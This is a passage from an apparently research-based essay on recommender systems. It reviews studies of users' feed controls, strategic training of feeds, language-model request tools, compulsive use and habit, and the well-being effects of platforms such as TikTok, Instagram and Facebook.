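In a first experiment with accounts that had watched cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos when the accounts kept watching cooking videos, 16% when they skipped every one, and 4.75% when they marked each one "Not interested". At 4.75%, the feed was no longer distinguishable from that of an account with no interests. In fifteen further runs on three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

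The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again and compared them with accounts that kept rejecting it. They called it a relapse if the returning account saw significantly more of the topic.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share in an account with no interests | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
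| Relapses after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues treat relapse as a weakness, which it is for someone trying to give up gambling. But a person who rejected cooking videos in January and took up cooking in March would want the feed to show them again, and a feed that never relapsed would not. TikTok's users have no way to say whether a rejection is temporary or should stand even if they watch a few of the rejected videos in weak moments.

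These accounts were also far more persistent than most people, followed one topic each, and did not replace the interest they rejected with a new one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that users can complain that the button does not work even when its measured effect is large. For example, someone who asked for no more betting videos may still be dissatisfied if the feed shows half as many.

Such findings also date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. Watching videos now had the strongest effect on the feed. Data obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that in some set-ups the recommender may have ignored the automated accounts' explicit actions. If so, such audits could understate how much control real people have.

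Instagram's controls do not appear to have had a comparable public audit. Outsiders also cannot tell from these experiments whether reinforcement learning makes a feed easier or harder to redirect, because they cannot switch that learning off and compare the results.

### Users who train their feeds

Many people work out or guess what the system records and adjust their behaviour to suit, rather than relying on the official buttons. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) distinguishes naive from strategic users in terms much like those of reinforcement learning. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic user maximises enjoyment over many steps, taking into account how current clicks affect later recommendations. A strategic user may therefore skip a song they like or sit through one they don't.

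To test whether people do this, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants, of whom they analysed 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so nothing they did could affect the music. Participants differed only in what they were told. Before the second session, the researchers told some that the system would rely more on likes and dislikes, told others that it would rely more on listening time, and gave the rest no new information. Separately, they had promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end.

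Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. The promise of recommendations, which mentioned no particular behaviour, also raised the number of ratings by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0. This suggests that people were not simply doing what the instructions seemed to ask. Participants promised recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song, so they gave up some listening to provide more feedback.

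In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is uncertain because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and its counts varied widely. The individual answers are more informative. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, and left others playing in an empty room, to stop the system from settling on a fixed profile of them.

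Using likes to steer recommendations gives users some agency, but it takes effort, and the experiment did not test whether it gets them better recommendations. It also makes the platform's data less reliable. A like may mean "I enjoyed this" or "show me something near this", and the mixture depends on how users think the current system works. Records collected under one recommender may therefore mislead engineers who use them to train the next. A/B tests can also be misleading. Likes might rise under a new version because its suggestions are worse and users are working harder to correct them.

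*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) argues that it is in platforms' own interest to earn users' trust. Users who trust a system to serve them well can behave naturally instead of trying to steer it, and natural behaviour is easier to learn from. If a feed gave users a dependable way to say they like a song but don't want more like it, both users and the platform would have less to guess.

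### Asking in plain language

Language models make it possible to let users simply say what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a written request to the weighted sum that an ordinary recommender already computes:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

The first part is the existing sum for user $u$ and item $i$. The new term $v$ estimates how well the item satisfies the user's request $r$, which could be "movies with inclement weather" or a standing rule such as "never recommend me war movies".

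A language model could judge this directly, but it would have to consider every item each time someone typed a request. The researchers therefore had one model write varied requests and another score how well particular films met them, producing 220,000 examples. They then trained a two-tower model, the design X uses to fetch posts, to estimate $v$ by imitating these scores. One network processes requests and the other processes films. The system can compute the film network's outputs in advance, so each new request requires only one run of the request network. This is fast enough to use both for retrieving items and for ordering them in the last stage.

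The team tested both what the tool makes possible and how it feels to use. To test what it makes possible, they used a language model to simulate a user trying to turn one person's film recommendations into another's. Filters for genre and decade left a gap between the two sets of recommendations, and adding written requests closed about 30% to 45% of that gap. This estimate is generous, because the simulated user could see the target recommendations and the researchers kept only its best attempt.

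Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests, in varying order.

| Average result | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| How controllable (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
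| Recommended films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, and people did not find typing requests noticeably more effort. However, with only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of engagement. The participants were also film enthusiasts looking for something to watch, so they had a clearer purpose than someone who opens a video app with nothing in mind. An eight-minute session also cannot show whether a standing request still works a month later, which requests made with TikTok's button sometimes do not.

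Other tools let users choose from a list instead of typing a request. Carroll and colleagues describe Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' adjustable value weights and Alexandria, a library of values such as "cheerful" or "knowledge" that users can select to reorder their feeds. A list helps people who would not know what to type, but someone else has written the options. Both tools also only reorder posts that the platform has already retrieved. If it retrieved 500 angry posts and three thoughtful ones, a user who chose "knowledge" would soon run out of thoughtful posts. Platforms' own tools tend to be cruder. TikTok lets users block keywords or reset the feed, and "see less often" buttons are common on other platforms.

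A more independent arrangement would put a personal AI agent between the user and the platform. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that works only for its user, sends the same request to several platforms and compares the results. It could ask for a laptop under 1.2 kg with 16 hours of battery life and ignore the countdown timers that hurry human shoppers. Platforms might refuse it access, sellers might manipulate their product descriptions to pass its checks, and it might follow a badly stated goal too literally.

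Sun limits the case mainly to shopping, because people can't delegate enjoying a video. An agent could still filter a social feed before its user saw it. The user would then have real control over what to leave out, but much less over what to bring in, because the agent can only choose from what the platform supplies.

### Who uses the controls

One objection to all these tools is that few people would change the defaults. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use the controls they already have, partly because some don't know about them. In Liu and colleagues' survey of YouTube users, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. On TikTok, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find the equivalent.

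Making feed controls visible would help, but someone who has used a control may use it only twice a year. Feed controls, like screen-time limits, do little for people who never turn them on. The default ranking decides nearly everything these people see, so a platform can't answer complaints about its defaults by pointing to its settings page.

*Beyond Possessive Agency*, by the legal scholar Will Mbioh, raises the more radical objection that agency is not something a user has. Mbioh argues that British and European law treats agency as a possession, which users bring to a platform and exercise through consent, content filters or the right to a feed not based on profiling. Drawing on feminist relational theory and the philosopher Karen Barad, Mbioh holds that on YouTube or TikTok the person and the system together produce the impulse to watch the next video, and that everyone's reactions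 train everyone else's feeds.

Mbioh's argument rests partly on the claim that these systems predict behaviour so accurately that there is almost no gap between prediction and action. Mbioh attributes this accuracy to the law of large numbers, by which averages over many people become very stable, but a stable average does not make individuals predictable. For example, a platform may know that 3% of viewers will like a video without knowing which viewers they will be.

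The relational view does not rely on that claim, and much of the view fits the measurements. Reachability depends on both the user and the model, so the same person with the same wishes can have plenty of it on one system and little on another. Stability depends on what other users do. If users and platforms jointly determine how much control users have, it makes sense to hold platforms responsible for their part, as Mbioh wants, instead of giving users a switch and leaving the rest to them.

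The stronger conclusion, that the user's contribution cannot be separated from the system's, is harder to accept. Kaplan and colleagues separated them in one respect by showing that copied accounts with identical histories got different feeds when they acted differently. But the researchers decided which topics those accounts would reject, whereas a person's wish to reject a topic may come partly from the feed.

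## Compulsive use and self-control

People who can steer a feed towards the videos they want may still watch for longer than they want. Compulsive use is use beyond what the person had planned or, on reflection, wants. If someone means to watch for 20 minutes and watches for 50, the compulsive use is 30 minutes.

In this definition, the plan is what the person intends, which can differ from what they expect. A man who has exceeded his plan every evening for a year may correctly predict that he will spend 50 minutes tonight and still intend to stop at 20.

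Heavy use is defined only by the time spent. If a retired woman sets aside three hours a day for gardening videos and is glad afterwards that she watched them, her use is heavy but not compulsive. A habit forms when using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. Some habits are welcome, such as watching a daily language lesson.

Studies of adolescents, such as Grund and Luciana's *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (2025), have begun to measure hours and compulsion separately. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) followed US youths for four years. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, those whose use became increasingly addictive were at greater risk of suicidal thoughts and attempts, while longer screen time at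 age ten was not associated with worse outcomes. This does not show that compulsive use caused the harm. The study also counted using screens to escape problems as a sign of addictive use, so children who already had problems would tend to score higher.

### Why researchers dispute the word "addiction"

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) explains that economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and poor self-control. Psychiatrists look for behaviour that a person has difficulty controlling and continues despite harmful consequences. Their main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but not social media addiction. Many surveys nevertheless measure "social media addiction" with questions adapted from research on drugs.

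*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok affects motivation the way addictive drugs do. In established addictions, people want the drug more and more without enjoying it more, and they keep pursuing it when it becomes less rewarding. The researchers had participants choose repeatedly whether to exert effort to earn time on an app, and inferred from these choices how much participants wanted that time.

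In the first experiment, 95 young adults enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix and seemed to want it no more, although the evidence for "no difference" in wanting was weak. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The first group did not want TikTok more than the second, and was no more likely to keep working for it when the researchers removed its colour and sound.

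One result is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that TikTok use differs from addiction. Removing colour and sound from TikTok reduced enjoyment by nearly one standard deviation, but participants as a whole wanted it about as much as before, which resembles the persistence found in addictions. The researchers did not remove colour and sound from Netflix, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also keep working for an ordinary form of entertainment after it became less enjoyable.

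Gunschera and colleagues do not deny that people struggle to control their use. Their results matter mainly for treatment, because methods designed for drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, may not suit a problem with different causes. Researchers can measure compulsive use whether or not it is an addiction.

### How habit multiplies temptation

The most informative measurements come from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*. They began with a model in which past use builds up a "habit stock" that makes further use more attractive. If $x_t$ is use in period $t$ and $s_t$ is the habit stock, then

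$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly habits fade. With $\rho = 0.5$, an hour of use adds 30 minutes to the next period's stock and 15 to the one after that.

Self-control enters through temptation, $\gamma$. Before the evening begins, a user values time on the app at $u(x_t, s_t)$. Once it begins, she chooses as though the value were

$$u(x_t, s_t) + \gamma x_t$$

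so every minute looks better by $\gamma$ than it did in advance. A user who foresees this may want a device that restrains her later. One who doesn't foresee it will underestimate her future use and see no need for restraint. Most people could be somewhere in between.

Habit multiplies the effect of temptation. Suppose temptation adds $D$ minutes a day directly, and each extra minute of regular use eventually strengthens the habit enough to add $h$ more. The total is then

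$$D + hD + h^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-h}$$

With $D = 20$ and $h = 0.5$, a temptation worth 20 minutes ends up adding 40.

### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 US adults in spring 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This use averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

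To measure habit, researchers paid a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. They announced the payment three weeks before the period began and kept recording use for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before payment, after the announcement | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
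| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks after payments ended, as expected if use is habit-forming. Participants predicted this persistence fairly accurately but did little with this knowledge. Someone planning ahead would have started cutting down as soon as they heard about the payment, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. The early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

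To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to choose their limits before they were tempted. Limits were optional, but 89% set one strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People without self-control problems would have little reason to pay for limits on their own use.

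Participants without either treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day. Compulsive use may have been greater than that, because most people largely foresaw how much they would use the apps, including use they would have preferred to avoid.

Using these results in their model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31%. Unlike the measured 22-minute effect of the limits, this estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. If habits amplify temptation this much, the effect of the limits should have grown as participants' habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, perhaps because people lost motivation. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and many participants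 postponed their limits. Other assumptions mostly gave figures above 31%.

Participants varied widely around the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. Even people who overuse an app can benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the annual loss from overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, compared with estimated benefits to users of $50 billion to over $300 billion for individual platforms.

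The experiment measures overuse of whole apps, so it cannot isolate how much comes from ranking by engagement, let alone from reinforcement learning. Participants' limits were tighter on web browsers than on YouTube or Instagram, although people can also reach social media through a browser.

According to Allcott and colleagues, a smaller, earlier experiment by Hoong (2021) also suggested substantial self-control problems. Their 2026 brief reports similar treatment effects among participants under 30, and cites a forthcoming experiment by Joshi, Kaur and Song in which digital-wellness programmes reduced addictive behaviours among college students. These studies do not establish how large the problem is for children, or on the short-video feeds that have spread since 2020.

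### Simulated users with habits and plans

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self takes the feed's content as given. Researchers in Milan have instead simulated users and recommenders that learn from each other. In Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, each user has a habitual system, which repeats what has paid off before, and a planning system, which works out where an action will lead. The user values action $a$ in state $s$ at

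$$Q(s,a) = \beta\,Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that habit values opening the app at 8 and going to bed at 3, while planning values them at 2 and 9. With $\beta = 0.5$, bed wins by 6 to 5. With $\beta = 0.4$, the app wins by 5.6 to 5.4. A small difference between two people can therefore produce opposite behaviour every night.

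The recommender is a multi-armed bandit, a simple learner that tracks the recent average reward from each kind of content. It gains reward when the user accepts a recommendation. In the simulations, it learned which of four kinds of content kept users most engaged. Users who relied more on planning were less likely to become addicted. The recommender does not plan ahead, so compulsive use in this model does not depend on a long planning horizon.

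Bolis and colleagues also hid the healthy state from users, and many more became addicted. They interpret this as showing the danger of not understanding one's situation. But addiction also rose among users with no planning system, who had no mental map that could be wrong, so the change may have done more than hide information. They also counted users as addicted whenever they weren't following the best possible policy, which would include people who were merely slow to learn.

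*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories and adds a second module to the recommender. The first module receives a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The second receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. In the simulation, short visits do little harm, but each has a 50% chance of becoming a long session with bad after-effects.

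When both modules pursued engagement, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted, while the others tended to leave. Few settled into moderate use. Replacing one engagement module with the module that discourages long sessions produced more moderate users, but many eventually left. Updating both modules after every interaction worked best, substantially reducing addiction and keeping moderate use stable.

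All these users are simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which states were harmful. A real platform can measure how long a session has lasted, but not whether the user will regret it. The design is worth testing on people, but the simulated results don't show how well it would work for them.

Platforms' objectives often conflict with users' self-control. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a notification system at Kuaishou that uses reinforcement learning on users' feedback and raised daily active users by 0.181%. That metric counts a visit that interrupted someone's evening work the same as one they were glad to make.

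### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the result of a spring 2022 experiment in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these clips a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip.

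The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group than in the second, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks, and total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

The proposed explanation is forced exploration. The recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders drew responses that revealed this interest, and the system then changed what it recommended. Several findings support this account. The mix of videos changed for weeks, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change.

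Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the mechanism is less certain. The share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% and then fell to 0.6% above normal. The theory also predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

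Habit could also account for some of the persistence. The later effects on late-night use were roughly a quarter to a half of the original effect, similar to the share that remained after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people. The researchers argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But if people watch more games at 2 a.m. than at noon, extra late-night viewing would by itself change the mix. Comparing the two groups' daytime feeds would help separate these explanations.

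The study did not measure sleep, well-being or whether people wanted the extra viewing. The mechanism it describes does not require a recommender that plans ahead, only one that keeps learning from what people watch. The platform's feed ranked videos by a weighted score of predicted responses.

A nudge inside such a feed gives the user a message and also generates new training data. A platform could limit the nudge's effect on training by showing it on a separate screen or by excluding responses to it from the training data. It would also need to track use for weeks after the campaign. The researchers suggest that platforms could deliberately use similar campaigns to discover users' hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the goal of reducing use.

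### Limits, pauses and penalties

Time limits are the best-supported remedy, but the 22-minute reduction overstates their benefit to someone who wants less screen time altogether. Participants spent about 12 of those minutes on other phone apps instead and reported using the six apps about 4 minutes more on other devices, leaving a net reduction of around 6 minutes. Some of the switching may have been welcome, since the other apps were ones people had been less inclined to restrict. Participants with limits also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended.

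Ordinary phone limits would probably have less effect than those in the experiment. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, whereas the tools on most phones are deep in settings menus and few people use them. Allcott and colleagues add that most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, let users override a limit immediately. In the experiment, only one in five people with limits had a version that allowed this. The rest had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for more time, or could not get it at all.

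A short wait may be enough if temptation fades quickly, because the user is then deciding whether to use the app in a few minutes rather than right now. It also still lets people use the app when they need to, such as to find an address in a message. Apps such as One Sec apply the same idea by making people pause before another app opens. Allcott and colleagues are analysing the different waiting times in a separate study, and describe the right amount of friction as an open question.

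Default limits would reach people who never look for such tools, but the level matters. A 2019 US Senate bill proposed a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. Allcott and colleagues' model implies that their participants would have spent about 105 minutes a day on the six apps if they had no self-control problems. Many people would therefore turn off a 30-minute limit.

Making an app less pleasant looks like an unpromising way to reduce compulsive use. In Gunschera and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed a grey, silent version of TikTok much less than the normal one, but were about as willing to work for it.

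The case for ending infinite scroll rests mostly on theory. A page that ends gives users a moment to remember what they had planned to do, which should reduce what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. But none of these experiments varied infinite scroll by itself. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their apps negligently, but the verdict does not measure how much any one feature adds to use. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive, and not merely engaging, if people use it in the moment but would reject it when choosing in advance. A platform could apply this test by asking users each evening whether they want infinite scroll the next day.

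Penalising long sessions in the reward has been tested only on simulated users. A penalty on every long session would also fall on the woman with her gardening videos. It would be fairer to penalise only time beyond the user's own plan. If $T$ is the time spent and $L$ the limit the user chose beforehand, the reward could be

$$R = T - \lambda \max(0,\, T - L)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the recommender gains no reward from minutes beyond the plan, and with a higher value it loses reward for them. A long-horizon system might still learn to influence users' plans, since longer limits would yield more reward. The more obvious obstacle is commercial, because complete success would reduce users' time on a platform by 31% if Allcott and colleagues' estimate holds for them. Kuaishou's engineers, by comparison, often work for gains of well under 1%.

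## Well-being and how feeds affect it

A person can use an app for longer than planned without becoming unhappy, or keep to a strict limit and still feel worse afterwards. Researchers therefore measure well-being separately from time spent and self-control, and their results depend considerably on which measure they choose.

### Measures that can disagree

Momentary mood is how someone feels now or has felt in the past half hour. Researchers measure it by sending people short surveys at random moments of the day, a method called experience sampling. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of how their life is going, often rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Symptom questionnaires ask how often people have had signs of depression or anxiety over the past few weeks.

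Other surveys measure people's experiences on particular platforms. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, follows a nationally representative panel of 1,965 US adults. Panel members report whether they experienced something on a platform that affected them negatively, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt meaningfully connected to other people. Facebook had already run surveys of this type. Documents from Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) describe one called TRIPS, in which users told the company about their bad experiences. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that by January 2025, bad experiences in the Neely panel had mostly held steady, while good ones had become more common on some platforms.

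Suppose a student joins a social network in her first term. She tends to open it when she is bored, and her mood at those moments is slightly worse than before. Through the network she finds a climbing club, and her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7. Her depression score stays the same. One evening a stranger insults her, and she reports a bad experience. Depending on which of these a researcher measures, the researcher could conclude that the network harmed her, helped her or made no difference.

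Studies usually report effects in standard deviations, which allows comparisons between different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.12 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 2.4% of people. The same average effect could also come from one person in ten improving by 0.6 standard deviations while nobody else changed.

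### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to switch off their accounts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The main sample was about 1,600 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to give it up for a month. Those who left reported higher well-being. They spent more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing family and friends, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

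*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about leaving the platform, which reduced the risk that they would give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Meta employees worked on the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

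At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| Improvement from leaving, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

On average, these effects are equivalent to 3.8% of people changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result no longer meets the usual standard of significance once the researchers adjust for the 61 outcomes they tested. Psychological interventions, such as courses of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and leaving Facebook had roughly a fifth of that effect.

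People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If those apps affect mood in similar ways, the harm from all of them together could be larger than 0.041, and this experiment could not detect it.

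Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, while no other group defined by age and sex gained half as much. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The gains from leaving Facebook were larger among people over 35.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and it measured mood during a tense election campaign, which is an unusual time to do so. The campaign probably does not explain the results, though, because people who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more from leaving.

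### When a whole college joins

These experiments removed individuals from platforms that their friends kept using. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied what happened when an entire community gained access. Facebook opened to one US college after another between February 2004 and September 2006. The researchers combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health.

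They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 0.12 at a college that gets Facebook and by 0.03 over the same period at a college still waiting for it. The difference of 0.09 is the estimated effect of Facebook, provided the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Mental health worsened by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This corresponds to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with the length of exposure and was strongest among students whose characteristics, such as age and sex, put them at higher risk of mental illness.

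Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to unfavourable comparisons with other students. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, who might feel left out when they saw other people's social lives. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs. This pattern fits what students were posting at the time.

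Facebook had no news feed in this period, so engagement ranking could not have caused these effects. A platform can apparently harm students just by letting them compare themselves with each other by looking at profiles. The study cannot show whether today's feeds make these comparisons more or less painful.

### Mood in the half hour after using Twitter

*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) measured mood much closer to the time of use. In spring 2021, the researchers sent 252 US Twitter users five surveys a day for a week and received 6,218 responses. Each survey asked whether people had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how they felt. The researchers compared each person's answers after using Twitter with their answers at other times, adjusting for how the person had felt in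 the previous survey.

People's well-being was 0.10 standard deviations lower after using Twitter, and their outrage was 0.19 higher. In-person social contact was associated with an increase in well-being of 0.15. But people also felt more strongly that they belonged to a community after using Twitter (+0.11), so a study of belonging alone would have made Twitter look beneficial. Heavy users were lonelier than light users, but people were no lonelier after using Twitter than at other times, so lonely people may use Twitter more often.

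The other results have the same problem. People may open Twitter because they are already angry or miserable, and the study cannot show whether the mood or the Twitter use came first. The largest fall in well-being, 0.25, occurred when people used Twitter to distract themselves from stress, which is when they are most likely to have felt bad beforehand. Scrolling through the feed was associated with a smaller fall of 0.08, and replying to other people with a greater sense of belonging.

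These figures are not directly comparable with those from the deactivation experiments. A dip of 0.10 within half an hour of use might disappear later the same day, whereas the election study asked people about the previous four weeks.

### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

A person can be better off on a platform than off it and still wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else continued as usual, and then how much they would need if the researchers were also paying other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how students would value deactivating all participants' accounts, including their own.

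| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| While others continue as usual | $55 | $47 |
| While the researchers also pay others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value of using the platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of staying off it while they do. If a world without the platform has a value of zero, the TikTok figures give

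$$u(1,X) = -24, \qquad u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55, \qquad u(0,X) = -79$$

By this estimate, the average user loses $24 by being on TikTok but would lose $79 by being the only one to quit, so she stays. She could make the same choice even with perfect self-control. Ordinary estimates of a platform's value to its users include only the $55 difference between these two losses.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. These users' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so the result does not reflect a general dislike of phones.

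Users' answers are less consistent when they are asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would, although 60% would pay for a shared month off. Among Instagram users, more preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay for the break (46%). A month's break on one campus differs from a platform never having existed, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages.

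Students also chose whether to take part, and of those who began the surveys, 57% agreed to join the TikTok study and 46% the Instagram study. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so Bursztyn and colleagues argue that doubts about the deactivation made their estimates of that value too high.

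This result also affects how to interpret the deactivation experiments, which paid individuals to quit. Someone who quits alone misses what her friends are still sharing, so the experiments could understate how much better people would feel if everyone quit together. They could also overstate this benefit if people who quit still hear important news from friends who stay.

### The dispute over teenagers

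The argument that social media causes large harm starts with timing. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, as social media spread. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2023 essay that social media was a major cause of an epidemic of mental illness among teenage girls. Braghieri and colleagues roughly calculated, under strong assumptions, that the introduction of Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

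Internal company research and teenagers' own reports both suggest that social media can harm well-being. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) cites press reports that Meta's own research found Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. In a survey of US adolescents summarised by the Social Science Research Council, 42.8% of TikTok users and 28.3% of Instagram users blamed those platforms for disrupted sleep, compared with 11.3% of text messaging users. Teenagers may be mistaken about what keeps them awake, but a general habit of blaming phones would not explain such large differences between apps.

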